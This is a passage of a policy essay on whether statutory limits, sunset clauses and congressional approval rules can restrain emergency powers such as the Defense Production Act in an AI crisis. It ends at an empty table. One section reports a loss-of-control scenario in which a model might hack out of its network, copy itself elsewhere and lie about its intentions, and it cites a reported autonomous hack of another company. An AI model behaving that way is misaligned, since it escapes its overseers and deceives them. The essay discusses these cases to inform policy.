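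These amendments suggest that a limit can also weaken when Congress renews a statute and each sponsor adds a purpose. None of them came in the first days of a crisis, so they do not show Congress surrendering under pressure. The DPA Modernization Act would partly continue this pattern and partly reverse it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would give public health more prominence in the definition and drop the requirement for an act of Congress before large purchases and subsidies. But it would also narrow Title I's priority power and end the president's power to waive notice to Congress of large loans.

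### What happened in other countries

The United States has had too few crises, and they differ too much, to isolate the effect of the law. Political scientists have therefore compared countries. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney examined sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so a yearly risk of 2 per cent, for example, would rise to 3.5 per cent.

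Lührmann and Rooney described their method in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), an article on their first results. They measured democratic decline with ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which draws on more than 3,000 country experts, and found 54 cases of substantial decline or breakdown. They combined this data with two lists of declared emergencies and adjusted for economic development, inequality and other factors. They also reported that 86 per cent of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy, but that figure means little without the rate for declines that did not coincide with one.

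The estimate also depends on the method. The paper's first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), covered the same number of democracies over the same years but put the increase at 59 per cent. It compared an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a democracy's illness and also worsen it.

The main difficulty with the evidence is telling whether emergencies cause democratic decline. An emergency might cause it by giving a leader new powers, but a leader who is already dismantling democracy has more reason to declare one, and a violent crisis can produce both the emergency and the decline. Lührmann and Rooney illustrate their argument with Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government jailed more than 40,000 people and fired more than 140,000 under the emergency that followed the failed 2016 coup. However, V-Dem data reported by van Lit (2026) in *Autocratic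 Counterfactuals* date the start of a Turkish decline to 2005, so the emergency may well have accelerated that decline but cannot have started it.

In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compares types of emergency in consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those over domestic, man-made events were. If emergency powers were enough to damage a democracy, disaster emergencies should damage it too. The result therefore suggests that much of the harm comes from the conflict or the leader's motives, though governments may also take milder powers after a flood than after a riot. In *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, Huq also tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mostly by building up the state's security apparatus and corroding politics, rather than through emergency powers.

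Countries that declare emergencies also differ systematically from those that do not. During the first wave of COVID-19 in 2020, governments declared as many emergencies as in the whole previous decade. According to the science news service idw, researchers in Gothenburg and Stockholm attributed the pattern partly to weak democracy, poor preparation and the example of neighbouring countries.

### Whether the design of the rules matters

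The dispute over statutory limits depends less on whether emergencies are dangerous than on whether stricter rules change what governments do. In *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that at least 137 countries had been under a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014, and that constitutions affected how often governments declared one.

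The book *State of Emergency* (2024) finds that where a constitution makes an emergency easier to declare, for instance by requiring fewer approvals, governments declare more of them over natural disasters but not over political turmoil. This weakens the case for an approval rule, because it suggests that procedural hurdles mostly deter the less worrying kind of emergency declaration. A government that feels politically threatened seems to declare an emergency even when the procedure is hard. An order to recombine the AI industry in a race with a rival power would probably resemble the turmoil cases more than the natural disasters.

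Governments also break the rules on declaring emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) identified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, about 13 per cent. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions, and unlawful emergencies followed political turmoil more often than natural disasters. Illegality was also more likely where a second chamber had to approve the emergency.

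That last result is directly relevant to the proposal that both houses of Congress should vote. Governments may ignore a rule when it becomes too demanding, or the result may be almost mechanical, since each extra requirement gives a government one more way to break the law. Even if the first explanation is right, the study did not find most declarations unlawful, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that constitutional rules have no effect in a crisis.

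All these studies share two weaknesses when applied to AI. First, countries do not choose their constitutions at random, and one with a history of coups may write stricter rules because it expects trouble. Second, the studies count declared emergencies, and Title I of the DPA does not require one. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's government under Narendra Modi used quasi-emergency mechanisms that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A dataset of declarations would miss much of that, as well as the example order.

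Van Lit tested the wider claim that strong institutions stop elected leaders from dismantling democracy. For each of 50 episodes of decline, the study looked for a country in the same region whose institutions were nearly identical to the declining country's in the two years before its decline, except for one feature. For example, Hungary before its decline in 2006 matched Albania in 2013 and 2014 except in the legislature's power to investigate. Across 21 such comparisons, no single formal institution reliably prevented decline, but lower ideological polarisation did.

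This supports Posner and Vermeule's emphasis on politics, with some reservations. No comparison had more than 50 episodes, and the one for hostility between political camps had only 28 matches, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Van Lit did not test emergency rules, and acknowledges that institutions might work in combination. Peltz, by contrast, found less abuse in countries with an independent high court, an opposition able to investigate the government, and well-designed emergency provisions.

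### Weak limits and visible lines

Defenders of limits can reply that most of this history concerns weak limits. Roosevelt's emergency of 1933 had no expiry date and needed no later vote, and the NEA contains only a disapproval rule. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* similarly argues that constitutions tend to specify who may declare an emergency but include too little about how it ends. The growth of emergency power under such rules does not show that a 30-day approval rule would fail.

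The reply is logically sound, but sceptics can still fairly ask why strong limits are so rare. Congress considered one in 1975 and rejected it. If legislators will not pass strict limits in calm times and can rewrite a statute in three days during a crisis, strong limits may be untested because they cannot survive politically for long.

Huq objects more fundamentally that Posner and Vermeule are wrong to treat law and politics as alternatives. In September 2008, with the financial system close to collapse, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee before the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, and begged for legislation. The executive could act faster than Congress and had more expertise, yet Paulson believed it had run out of legal authority and money. During the 2011 dispute over the federal debt limit, Posner and Vermeule publicly urged Barack Obama to raise the limit on his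 own. Obama declined and negotiated with Congress.

Posner and Vermeule would answer that Congress did pass the bailout, largely on the executive's terms. But Paulson had to ask for it, and Congress bargained before it agreed. The example also shows that limits on spending are the hardest to evade. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids agencies to spend more than Congress has appropriated, with criminal penalties for officials who do. A programme office that had to pay for chips and computing time would soon reach that limit, unless Congress had already given it a large fund.

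Political constraint may also depend on a legal limit that voters can see. According to a review of *The Executive Unbound* in the online magazine Law & Liberty, presidents sought approval from Congress for all three major wars since the Cold War, and polls over two decades showed that large majorities wanted them to. Voters who know little about a threat can still notice that a president skipped a vote in Congress. On this view, a statute with a clear deadline gives the opposition a simple issue to campaign on, even if no court ever enforces it.

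One of Huq's examples is a strong legal limit that gave way in a crisis. He credits the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required a special court's approval for national-security wiretaps, with working at least until 2001. The executive bypassed it after the September 11 attacks. Huq thinks law and politics together can restrain a president, but fears that changes in national politics are making this rarer.

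## The case that tight limits are dangerous in an AI emergency

Some people think an AI emergency would require the kind of executive that alarms reformers, one that can act before Congress and the courts do. They worry less about a president keeping a power too long than about a disaster developing while lawyers argue over whether the law allows the president to respond. In their view, a limit is dangerous if it forbids or delays the only step that would have worked.

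### Emergencies that unfold in days

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of what such an emergency might look like. It considers an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model's weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon.

In their loss-of-control scenario, a company's previous model made its AI research two to three times faster, and the new one makes it about ten times faster. The company's safety staff fear that the new model may soon be able to hack its way out of the secure network and copy itself to a remote data centre. They do not think they could tell if the model were lying about its intentions. The company uses the model for further research anyway, because it fears that a less careful competitor would otherwise overtake it. Some employees are alarmed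 but do not know whom in government to contact.

This scenario is a serious problem for the narrow trigger in the reformers' package, which requires an attack or accident to have happened first, because neither has happened when the staff raise the alarm. A president who waited for one might find the model already running on computers that no American court or agency can reach. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that losing control of AI systems more powerful than people would be irreversible, so a government could not count on learning from its first mistake.

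The scenario also shows why one careful company cannot solve the problem alone. If it stops, its competitors carry on, so each company has a reason to continue as long as the others do. An authority over all of them could stop them all at once.

Some of this has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's models autonomously hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without OpenAI intending it, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In September a coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to Senate leaders about a summer "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" (ARI 2026). The groups added that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

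When an incident involves several companies, their separation could hinder the response. Investigators might need to run two developers' models together to reproduce a failure. One developer might know how to contain a fault that a competitor has only just discovered. The companies could share some of this voluntarily, but doing so could raise antitrust problems and would give away valuable secrets. The reformers' bar on sharing would stop the government from ordering even a brief exchange.

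That is a good argument for some power to combine firms, though it rests on what might happen. Wasil and colleagues did not ask for such a power. Their ten recommendations include regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline, inspectors inside the companies, response plans with agreed triggers, and drills. Most of these must be in place before the emergency starts. Without inspectors, even a president with unlimited authority might learn of the danger too late or order the wrong thing.

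### What the president can already order

In September 2026 Donald Trump said that the government could already rein in AI threats with the Defense Production Act (DPA) and existing national security laws. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported this claim and experts' warning that nobody had tested these tools on frontier models. If Trump is right, Congress doesn't need to create new powers, only to avoid narrowing the existing ones.

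The claim is more convincing for combining companies than for stopping them. Congress wrote Title I of the DPA to get goods and services delivered, and did not include a specific procedure for shutting down a dangerous product. A president could try to shut one down indirectly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that government control over who gets computing power might amount to a ban on frontier training outside a state project, without nationalising any company. Lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. If it did, a president who wanted only to stop one dangerous model might end up controlling much of the industry's computing power.

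The administration has also made demands of developers without a new statute. In October 2026 the Washington Examiner reported that Trump had announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and that a law requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. This gives Trump's claim some support. But a company that agrees to hire an auditor or delay a launch might still go to court over an order to switch off its best model.

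### Bills that would let the government stop a model

Members of Congress proposed several new emergency powers over AI in the second half of 2026, but none had become law by early December. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) describes one of these powers in detail. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, so the secretary would not have to wait for an accident. The risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The model would have to help with a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the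 control of its developer or user.

The secretary would start with a provisional order and could then replace it with a final one.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A preliminary determination, with notice to the developer unless there is no time | A written finding that gives facts and reasons |
| Length | At most 45 days, with no second order unless the facts are materially different | 90 days, renewable any number of times on a new finding |
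| Appeal | A hearing at the Commerce Department, with a decision within 30 days of the developer's application; courts may hear only claims that the law itself is unconstitutional | The federal district court in Washington, then the court of appeals there |
| Role of Congress | Receives a copy within three days | Receives a copy within three days |

An order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer break it, which could include the cloud company that hosts the model. It would cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. These penalties are much heavier than the DPA's $10,000 fine.

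This design accommodates the argument for speed, because for up to 45 days no court could lift an order against a developer on ordinary legal grounds. People who want firm limits will be less happy that the secretary could then renew a final order every 90 days for years without a vote in Congress. A court could set that order aside only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard that leaves judges plenty of room to defer to the secretary.

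People who want broad powers could also object that each order has to name a developer and the models it covers, and that the secretary has to find those models dangerous. In the scenario described by Wasil and colleagues, the secretary could halt the company with the alarming test results, but not a competitor a few weeks behind whose model had not yet shown the same signs. The power would therefore do little to reduce the competition that led the company to take the risk.

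The bill would also take away some federal power. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the new procedure as the only way for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The text expressly includes the president, and lets developers sue over restrictions imposed in any other way. A president who found the procedure inadequate could not use the DPA for the same purpose. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, raised a related worry that a draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers arguably made it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today.

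Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, but its original co-leader, the Republican Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill still lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

They consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, the strongest of the current proposals. The commerce secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and government evaluators would work inside the companies. The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or limit the inputs to their development. Such limits might slow a race between companies better than orders against one model at a time. But most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, while the emergency power to halt models would begin almost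 at once. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" and due process, but gave no maximum length for an order and no route of appeal.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. With a licence like this, the government wouldn't have to act first to keep a model off the market. The licence would do less about a model that is dangerous while still inside the company, as in the loss-of-control scenario.

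The July "kill switch" bill is closer to an ordinary emergency power. Its bipartisan sponsors proposed it in response to the Hugging Face incident, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported that the government could also restrict a risky model without shutting it down. Neither Law360's summary nor Baeza Garcia's mentions a time limit or an appeal, safeguards that matter a great deal for a power this sweeping.

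### Stopping firms and combining them

All these proposals are about stopping, restricting or approving models. The emergency section of the July FRONTIER Act contains no power to pool computing power, move one developer's weights to another's data centre or make a chip maker reserve its output. Congress can therefore give the executive a strong power to halt AI development without giving it a new power to recombine the industry.

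The separation is not perfect, because a government can use a power to halt as leverage. Under the July text, a restriction may depend on whether a developer has "specified safeguards or security measures". The secretary could forbid three developers to run their models outside a very secure facility when only the government's cluster qualified. The developers might then move their weights there to stay in business. The text offers some protection, since the secretary must lift an order once the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that had secured its own data centre could also apply for release, but the secretary would decide the application.

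How much the government needs a power to combine depends on the emergency. If a company is losing control of its own model, the first step is to stop the model, which does not require competitors to hand over anything. An order to halt would do little about stolen weights, because the thief would ignore it. In that case, the government might want several developers' best models, and a lot of computing time, to find and repair weaknesses before the thief could exploit them. It could buy most of that as existing services, with priority orders if necessary, without moving the developers' weights.

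A rival country's sudden lead is the emergency that best justifies combining firms. Stopping American models would widen the gap, while pooling chips and researchers might close it. But this emergency is also the least likely to require a decision within days, since training a large model takes weeks or months even after the chips are in place. The need for speed is therefore a weaker argument against tight limits here than in other emergencies.

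Supporters of broad powers could answer that AI makes short delays matter more. If a rival's research were moving ten times faster, the rival would make as much progress in 30 days as it used to make in about ten months. This is a strong objection to any rule that makes the president wait for permission to begin, but not to one that lets the president begin at once and requires approval within 30 days.

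The need for speed therefore justifies letting the president act alone for a short first period, but not extending that period. After a month, Congress has had time to meet, and the government has had time to write down its evidence.

A short first period is safer for halting a model than for combining firms. If a halt proves mistaken, the developer can switch the model back on, although it will have lost money and its customers may have suffered. An order to pool weights is much harder to undo. A statute could therefore give the president wide power to halt models for a few weeks and much narrower power to combine firms, with weights staying under their owners' control wherever possible.

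### Checks inside a state-led project

A government might set up a central AI project regardless of the statute, or Congress might authorise one. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is likely or desirable, and asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens.

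The most important proposal is a board of technical experts whose authority comes from Congress. The board could approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or giving an AI system wider permissions. Both the technical staff and the leadership could trigger an emergency pause. The project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the risk of catastrophe.

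Staff could object through a formal dissent channel, with a representative speaking for them to keep them anonymous. Urgent warnings would go directly to top leaders through a system modeled on CRITIC, which US intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The project would also prepare plans for several kinds of crisis, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

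These checks could work from the first day and would not slow the response to a fast emergency much. They would also apply to a danger that the July FRONTIER Act largely does not cover, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. The commerce secretary might therefore have no power under that bill to halt a model because of how a lawful government programme was using it.

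But a board inside the project would replace the independent vetoes of the chip maker, the cloud company and the developers with a single veto, held by people the government might be able to choose. The board would also need its legal authority before the emergency, because a president who created the project by executive order could abolish the board the same way. Congress could deal with this by forbidding any order to combine developers' models until a board with statutory powers was in place. That would require Congress to plan for a project that many of its members might not want.

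## Whether expiry dates end emergency powers

The reformers' package would make every emergency order lapse after 30 days. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Like an approval rule, it requires a power's supporters to win a vote to keep it. The Defense Production Act (DPA) has had a sunset clause since Congress passed it in 1950. Its supporters have nearly always won these votes, and Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service. But in 1953 Congress let the Act's strongest powers expire, and it never restored them.

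### What expires and who can renew it

An expiry date can apply to a statute, to a declaration of emergency or to a single order.

| What expires | Who can renew it | Example | Effect on the example order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statute | Congress | Most of the DPA | No new orders after the date, though existing contracts may continue |
| The declaration | The president | The one-year limit in the National Emergencies Act | None under Title I of the DPA, which needs no declaration |
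| The order | Whoever the statute names | The 90-day final orders in the July FRONTIER Act, which the commerce secretary could renew | The programme office loses its authority unless someone renews the order |

A date does little if the person who holds the power can also extend it, as presidents do with their own declarations.

When a whole statute expires, Congress decides whether to renew it, but the choice is crude. The Pentagon uses Title I of the DPA for routine defence contracts, so few legislators would let the Act expire to stop the example order, because that would disrupt those contracts too. If each order had its own expiry date, Congress could let one lapse without affecting the rest of the Act.

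The length of the term also matters. The 2019 renewal of the DPA lasted six years, so a president who signed the example order just after a similar renewal could run the programme through several generations of AI models before the next expiry date. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a short extension may give members more time to work on amendments. The recent short extensions changed little except the date, although a House committee has approved the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the DPA to 2031.

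Congress used to renew the DPA mostly in separate bills, but it put the last four extensions in defence authorization or government funding acts. The September 2026 stopgap (Congressional Record, 2026) extends the DPA in a single sentence, between a provision on food aid and one on fees for regulating toxic chemicals. A member who objected to how the president was using the DPA could have voted against the extension only by voting against funding the government. Congress could require a separate vote on every renewal, but a later Congress could override that requirement in the same bill that extended the power.

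### Three expiries of the Defense Production Act

According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, when the DPA came up for renewal in 1953, near the end of the Korean War, Congress kept Titles I, III and VII and let the other four expire, including the powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages. The requisition power might have let a president take a developer's weights without arguing over whether hosting them was a service the company already performed.

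This is the best American evidence that an expiry date can permanently remove a strong government power over industry. However, Dwight Eisenhower, who had taken office that January, had told Congress that he would not ask it to renew the wage and price controls. For those controls at least, the expiry date made a repeal unnecessary, but the president was not trying to keep them.

The Act lapsed again from October 1990 to August 1991, which included all the fighting in the Gulf War. In January 1991 George H. W. Bush signed an executive order that let agencies keep giving military contracts priority under other statutes, including the Selective Service Act. The lapse therefore did not stop the government from directing industry for the war.

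The DPA most recently lapsed on 1 October 2025, the day a government shutdown began. Congress revived it in the act that ended the shutdown, which the president signed on 12 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). For six weeks the president could not issue new orders under Title I. But section 717 of the DPA preserves contracts and other obligations the government entered into before an expiry, so the lapse did not cancel work already under way.

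The shutdown was mainly over health insurance subsidies, not the president's power to direct industry. Tying the DPA to a funding bill makes the Act easy to renew, but it also means an unrelated dispute can make it lapse. Such a lapse is poor evidence that Congress is checking the president.

The act that ended the shutdown extended the DPA to 30 January 2026. The annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September, and the stopgap extended it to 11 December. As of 5 December 2026, the DPA is still in force.

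Another short extension looks likely. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, expects a stopgap funding bill that runs into February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The administration has reportedly suggested 31 March. If that bill also extends the DPA, the Act will have had five expiry dates in about a year and a half.

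### The sections that never expire

Four sections of the DPA have no expiry date. Under section 104, the Act does not authorise wage or price controls unless Congress has approved them first. Section 721 lets the president block certain foreign takeovers. Section 707 protects companies from liability for obeying orders, and section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors.

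The last two matter a great deal for recombination. If the rest of the DPA expired, the government could no longer use Title I to order three developers to put their weights on one cluster. It could still sponsor an agreement in which they did the same thing, and they would keep the antitrust defence. Each agreement expires after five years, but executive officials can renew it without a vote in Congress.

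Making section 707 permanent is reasonable because a company that obeyed a valid order should not lose its protection when the Act lapses. But the section also covers invalid orders, so a company that obeyed an order issued after the expiry date could at least try to claim the section's protection.

Congress did set an expiry date for a similar protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share information about cyber threats. That shield also expires on 11 December. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. If Congress put an expiry date on section 707, AI companies would probably lobby for renewal too.

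### Surveillance powers that expired

Expiry dates have had more effect on surveillance law. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records for intelligence investigations, was one of the two that stayed temporary.

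From 2006 the government used section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress extended the section several times while the public knew nothing about the programme. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed it in 2013, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorise it. The section expired on 1 June, and the next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored the section but ended bulk collection.

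Section 215's expiry date did not stop bulk collection while the collection was secret. Once the collection became public, the date forced a vote that supporters could not win without concessions. Section 215 lapsed again in March 2020, after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal, but agencies could still use it in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a newer test of expiry dates. Congress passed it in 2008 to let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, with help from American companies, without a separate court order for each target. Agencies had almost 350,000 targets in 2025. They also collect Americans' messages with those targets, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant.

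Section 702's expiry dates have repeatedly given Congress a chance to change it. The 2024 renewal made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026). It wrote the FBI's approval procedures for searches of Americans' data into law. The FBI's published count of those searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026) warned in testimony to Congress that the FBI does not track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher.

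The same renewal also widened the power by letting the government compel help from what Goitein called a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. Supporters of a limit on AI orders would face the same risk, because every renewal bill can also add companies, purposes or kinds of data.

On 11 June 2026 the House failed to extend section 702, and it expired the next day, for the first time since 2008, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had opposed an extension since Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies. They seem to have distrusted the person who would run the programme, so the immediate reason had little to do with privacy. Such distrust is a reasonable ground for refusing a renewal, but nobody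 can count on it in advance.

Surveillance under section 702 continued after the power expired. The court that oversees it had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, and the law lets existing orders run until they expire. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies remain bound by the government's existing directives, keep their liability protection and can still face contempt proceedings if they refuse to comply. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports a Brennan Center calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the power expired.

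The grace period weakened the sunset but may also have made it politically possible to let the power expire. Michigan Public (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702. Supporters warned that surveillance would "go dark" without a renewal, and the Brennan Center could reply that it would not. If legislators had expected to lose the intelligence overnight, they might have voted differently. A drafter who wants Congress to be willing to let an AI power expire might therefore allow time to wind a programme down, but the programme would keep running in the meantime.

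Supporters of section 702 are trying to restore it before the new Congress meets. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) names Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner among those pressing for a vote. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the plan is to use the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include section 702. More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding it without proper debate and a vote.

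Two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, had also prepared for the lapse. In June they asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. An expiry date will not end a power for long if the president can claim the same power from another source.

### Renewals in Britain and Australia

In *Do sunset clauses work?*, Blackbourn (2016) reports that expiry dates in Australian and British anti-terrorism laws have rarely ended the powers they covered. Blackbourn argues from parliamentary debates that legislators set the dates for accountability rather than to end the powers. They had passed exceptional measures quickly during a crisis and wanted to make a later parliament reconsider them.

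British parliaments did not always scrutinize emergency powers closely before renewing them. After the September 2001 attacks, Britain allowed the government to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely, subject to renewal. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that only four members spoke when the House of Lords debated renewal in 2003, including the minister proposing it. Only 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate, in 2006, on renewing the control orders that replaced detention. Parliamentary rules often limited such debates to an hour and a half. Indefinite detention ended because Britain's highest court ruled in December 2004 that it violated human rights, and Parliament then replaced it.

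In Australia, a 2003 law let the domestic intelligence agency seek warrants to question and detain people who were not suspects. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that politics, not the official review, would decide whether Parliament renewed these powers. Parliament extended them several times. In 2020 it abolished the detention power, which the agency had never used, and widened the questioning power in the same act. Parliament gave up a power that the executive could easily do without, as happened with America's wage and price controls in 1953.

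Expiry dates may still be useful despite these cases. A parliament may renew a power because it still needs it, and officials may use a power more carefully if they know they will have to defend it. The DPA's total of 53 renewals does not measure how often expiry dates fail, because Congress adds to the count when it passes several short extensions after failing to agree on a long one.

Powers without an expiry date can be even harder to end. Congress set no end date when it authorised war against those responsible for the September 2001 attacks, or when it authorised war in Iraq in 2002. It did not repeal the Iraq authorisation until December 2025. Lauenroth (2025) argues in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* that sunsets would almost certainly have produced a narrower counterterrorism authorisation and removed the risk of future abuse of the Iraq authorisation. This is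 plausible for Iraq, where the original purpose had disappeared, but less certain for counterterrorism, because Congress has repeatedly renewed section 702.

### The price of a sunset

A sunset can also help a government get a power that the legislature would otherwise refuse. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, describe the argument that an expiry date is the "spoonful of sugar" that helps bad legislation through parliament. If this is right, a sunset that Congress always renews is worse than none, because the power lasts even though Congress would not have passed it as a permanent one.

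The argument is hard to test, because nobody can rerun a vote with the expiry date removed. The Patriot Act partly fits it, since some members of Congress insisted on expiry dates and most of the provisions with expiry dates later became permanent. But the Act passed 98 to 1 in the Senate and 357 to 66 in the House, so it would probably have passed without expiry dates, though perhaps with narrower powers. Expiry dates are likely to matter more to the outcome when a vote is close.

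In the example order, an expiry date would help the chip maker and the cloud company more than the developers, whose weights the programme office could already have copied. The government can hand back a facility, as it did with the telephone network in 1919 and the railways in 1920. But even the chip maker and the cloud company would be free only if the contracts made under the order ended too. Congress would have to provide for that explicitly, because the programme office could otherwise argue under section 717 of the DPA for keeping the contracts in force.

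A sponsor who needed votes for a power to pool model weights might still offer a 30-day limit in exchange. Legislators who wanted to keep the industry separated would concede a lot by accepting that offer and get very little in return.

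## Whether Congress will vote to stop or refuse an emergency

How effective a 30-day limit is depends on who has to vote when it expires and how many votes they need. Under the National Emergencies Act (NEA), an emergency can continue without a vote in Congress. Opponents have to vote to end it, and since 1985 they have also had to overcome the president's veto.

### From declaration to termination

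An emergency under the NEA goes through these steps:

1. The president declares it, publishes the declaration in the Federal Register and sends it to Congress. The president must also name the statutes whose powers the government will use, either then or in a later order.
2. Every six months, each house is supposed to meet to consider a vote on ending the emergency.
3. Any member can propose a resolution to end it. A committee then has 15 days to report the resolution, and the full house has three more days to vote. The other house follows the same timetable.
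4. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice of renewal in the 90 days before the anniversary. The president can renew it every year without limit.

The third step was a powerful check when Congress passed the Act in 1976, because simple majorities of both houses could end an emergency with a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) made that impossible. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge had let him remain in the country. The House of Representatives voted to deport him and five others under a statute that let either house overrule such decisions. The Supreme Court ruled that overruling them required a measure passed by both houses and sent to the president.

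In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution in the NEA with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

### How many votes each rule requires

If every member votes, the two rules compare as follows:

| | Disapproval rule (the NEA since 1985) | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | The emergency continues | The emergency ends |
| Votes the president needs | 34 senators or 146 representatives | 218 representatives, and either 51 senators or 50 and the vice president |
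| Votes opponents need | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 51 senators or 218 representatives |

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, so an emergency can survive with the support of 34 senators even if the other 66 and all 435 representatives want to end it. If emergencies instead required approval by Congress, the president would need 51 senators, or 50 and the vice president, as well as a majority of the House.

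These figures assume that senators cannot filibuster. If they could, the president would need 60 senators to bring an approval resolution to a vote, and 41 opponents could end an emergency that most of Congress supported.

### The votes since 2019

For decades almost nobody in Congress tried to end an emergency. The main exception came in 2005, when George W. Bush suspended a law on minimum wages for federal construction work after Hurricane Katrina. Representative George Miller used the NEA's timetable to force a House vote, and Bush restored the law before the vote took place. The threat worked, probably because some Republicans were unhappy with the suspension.

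In February 2019 Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, after Congress refused to provide the sum he wanted. Both houses voted twice that year to end it. The table gives the main votes since then, with votes to end the emergency first.

| Emergency | House | Senate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
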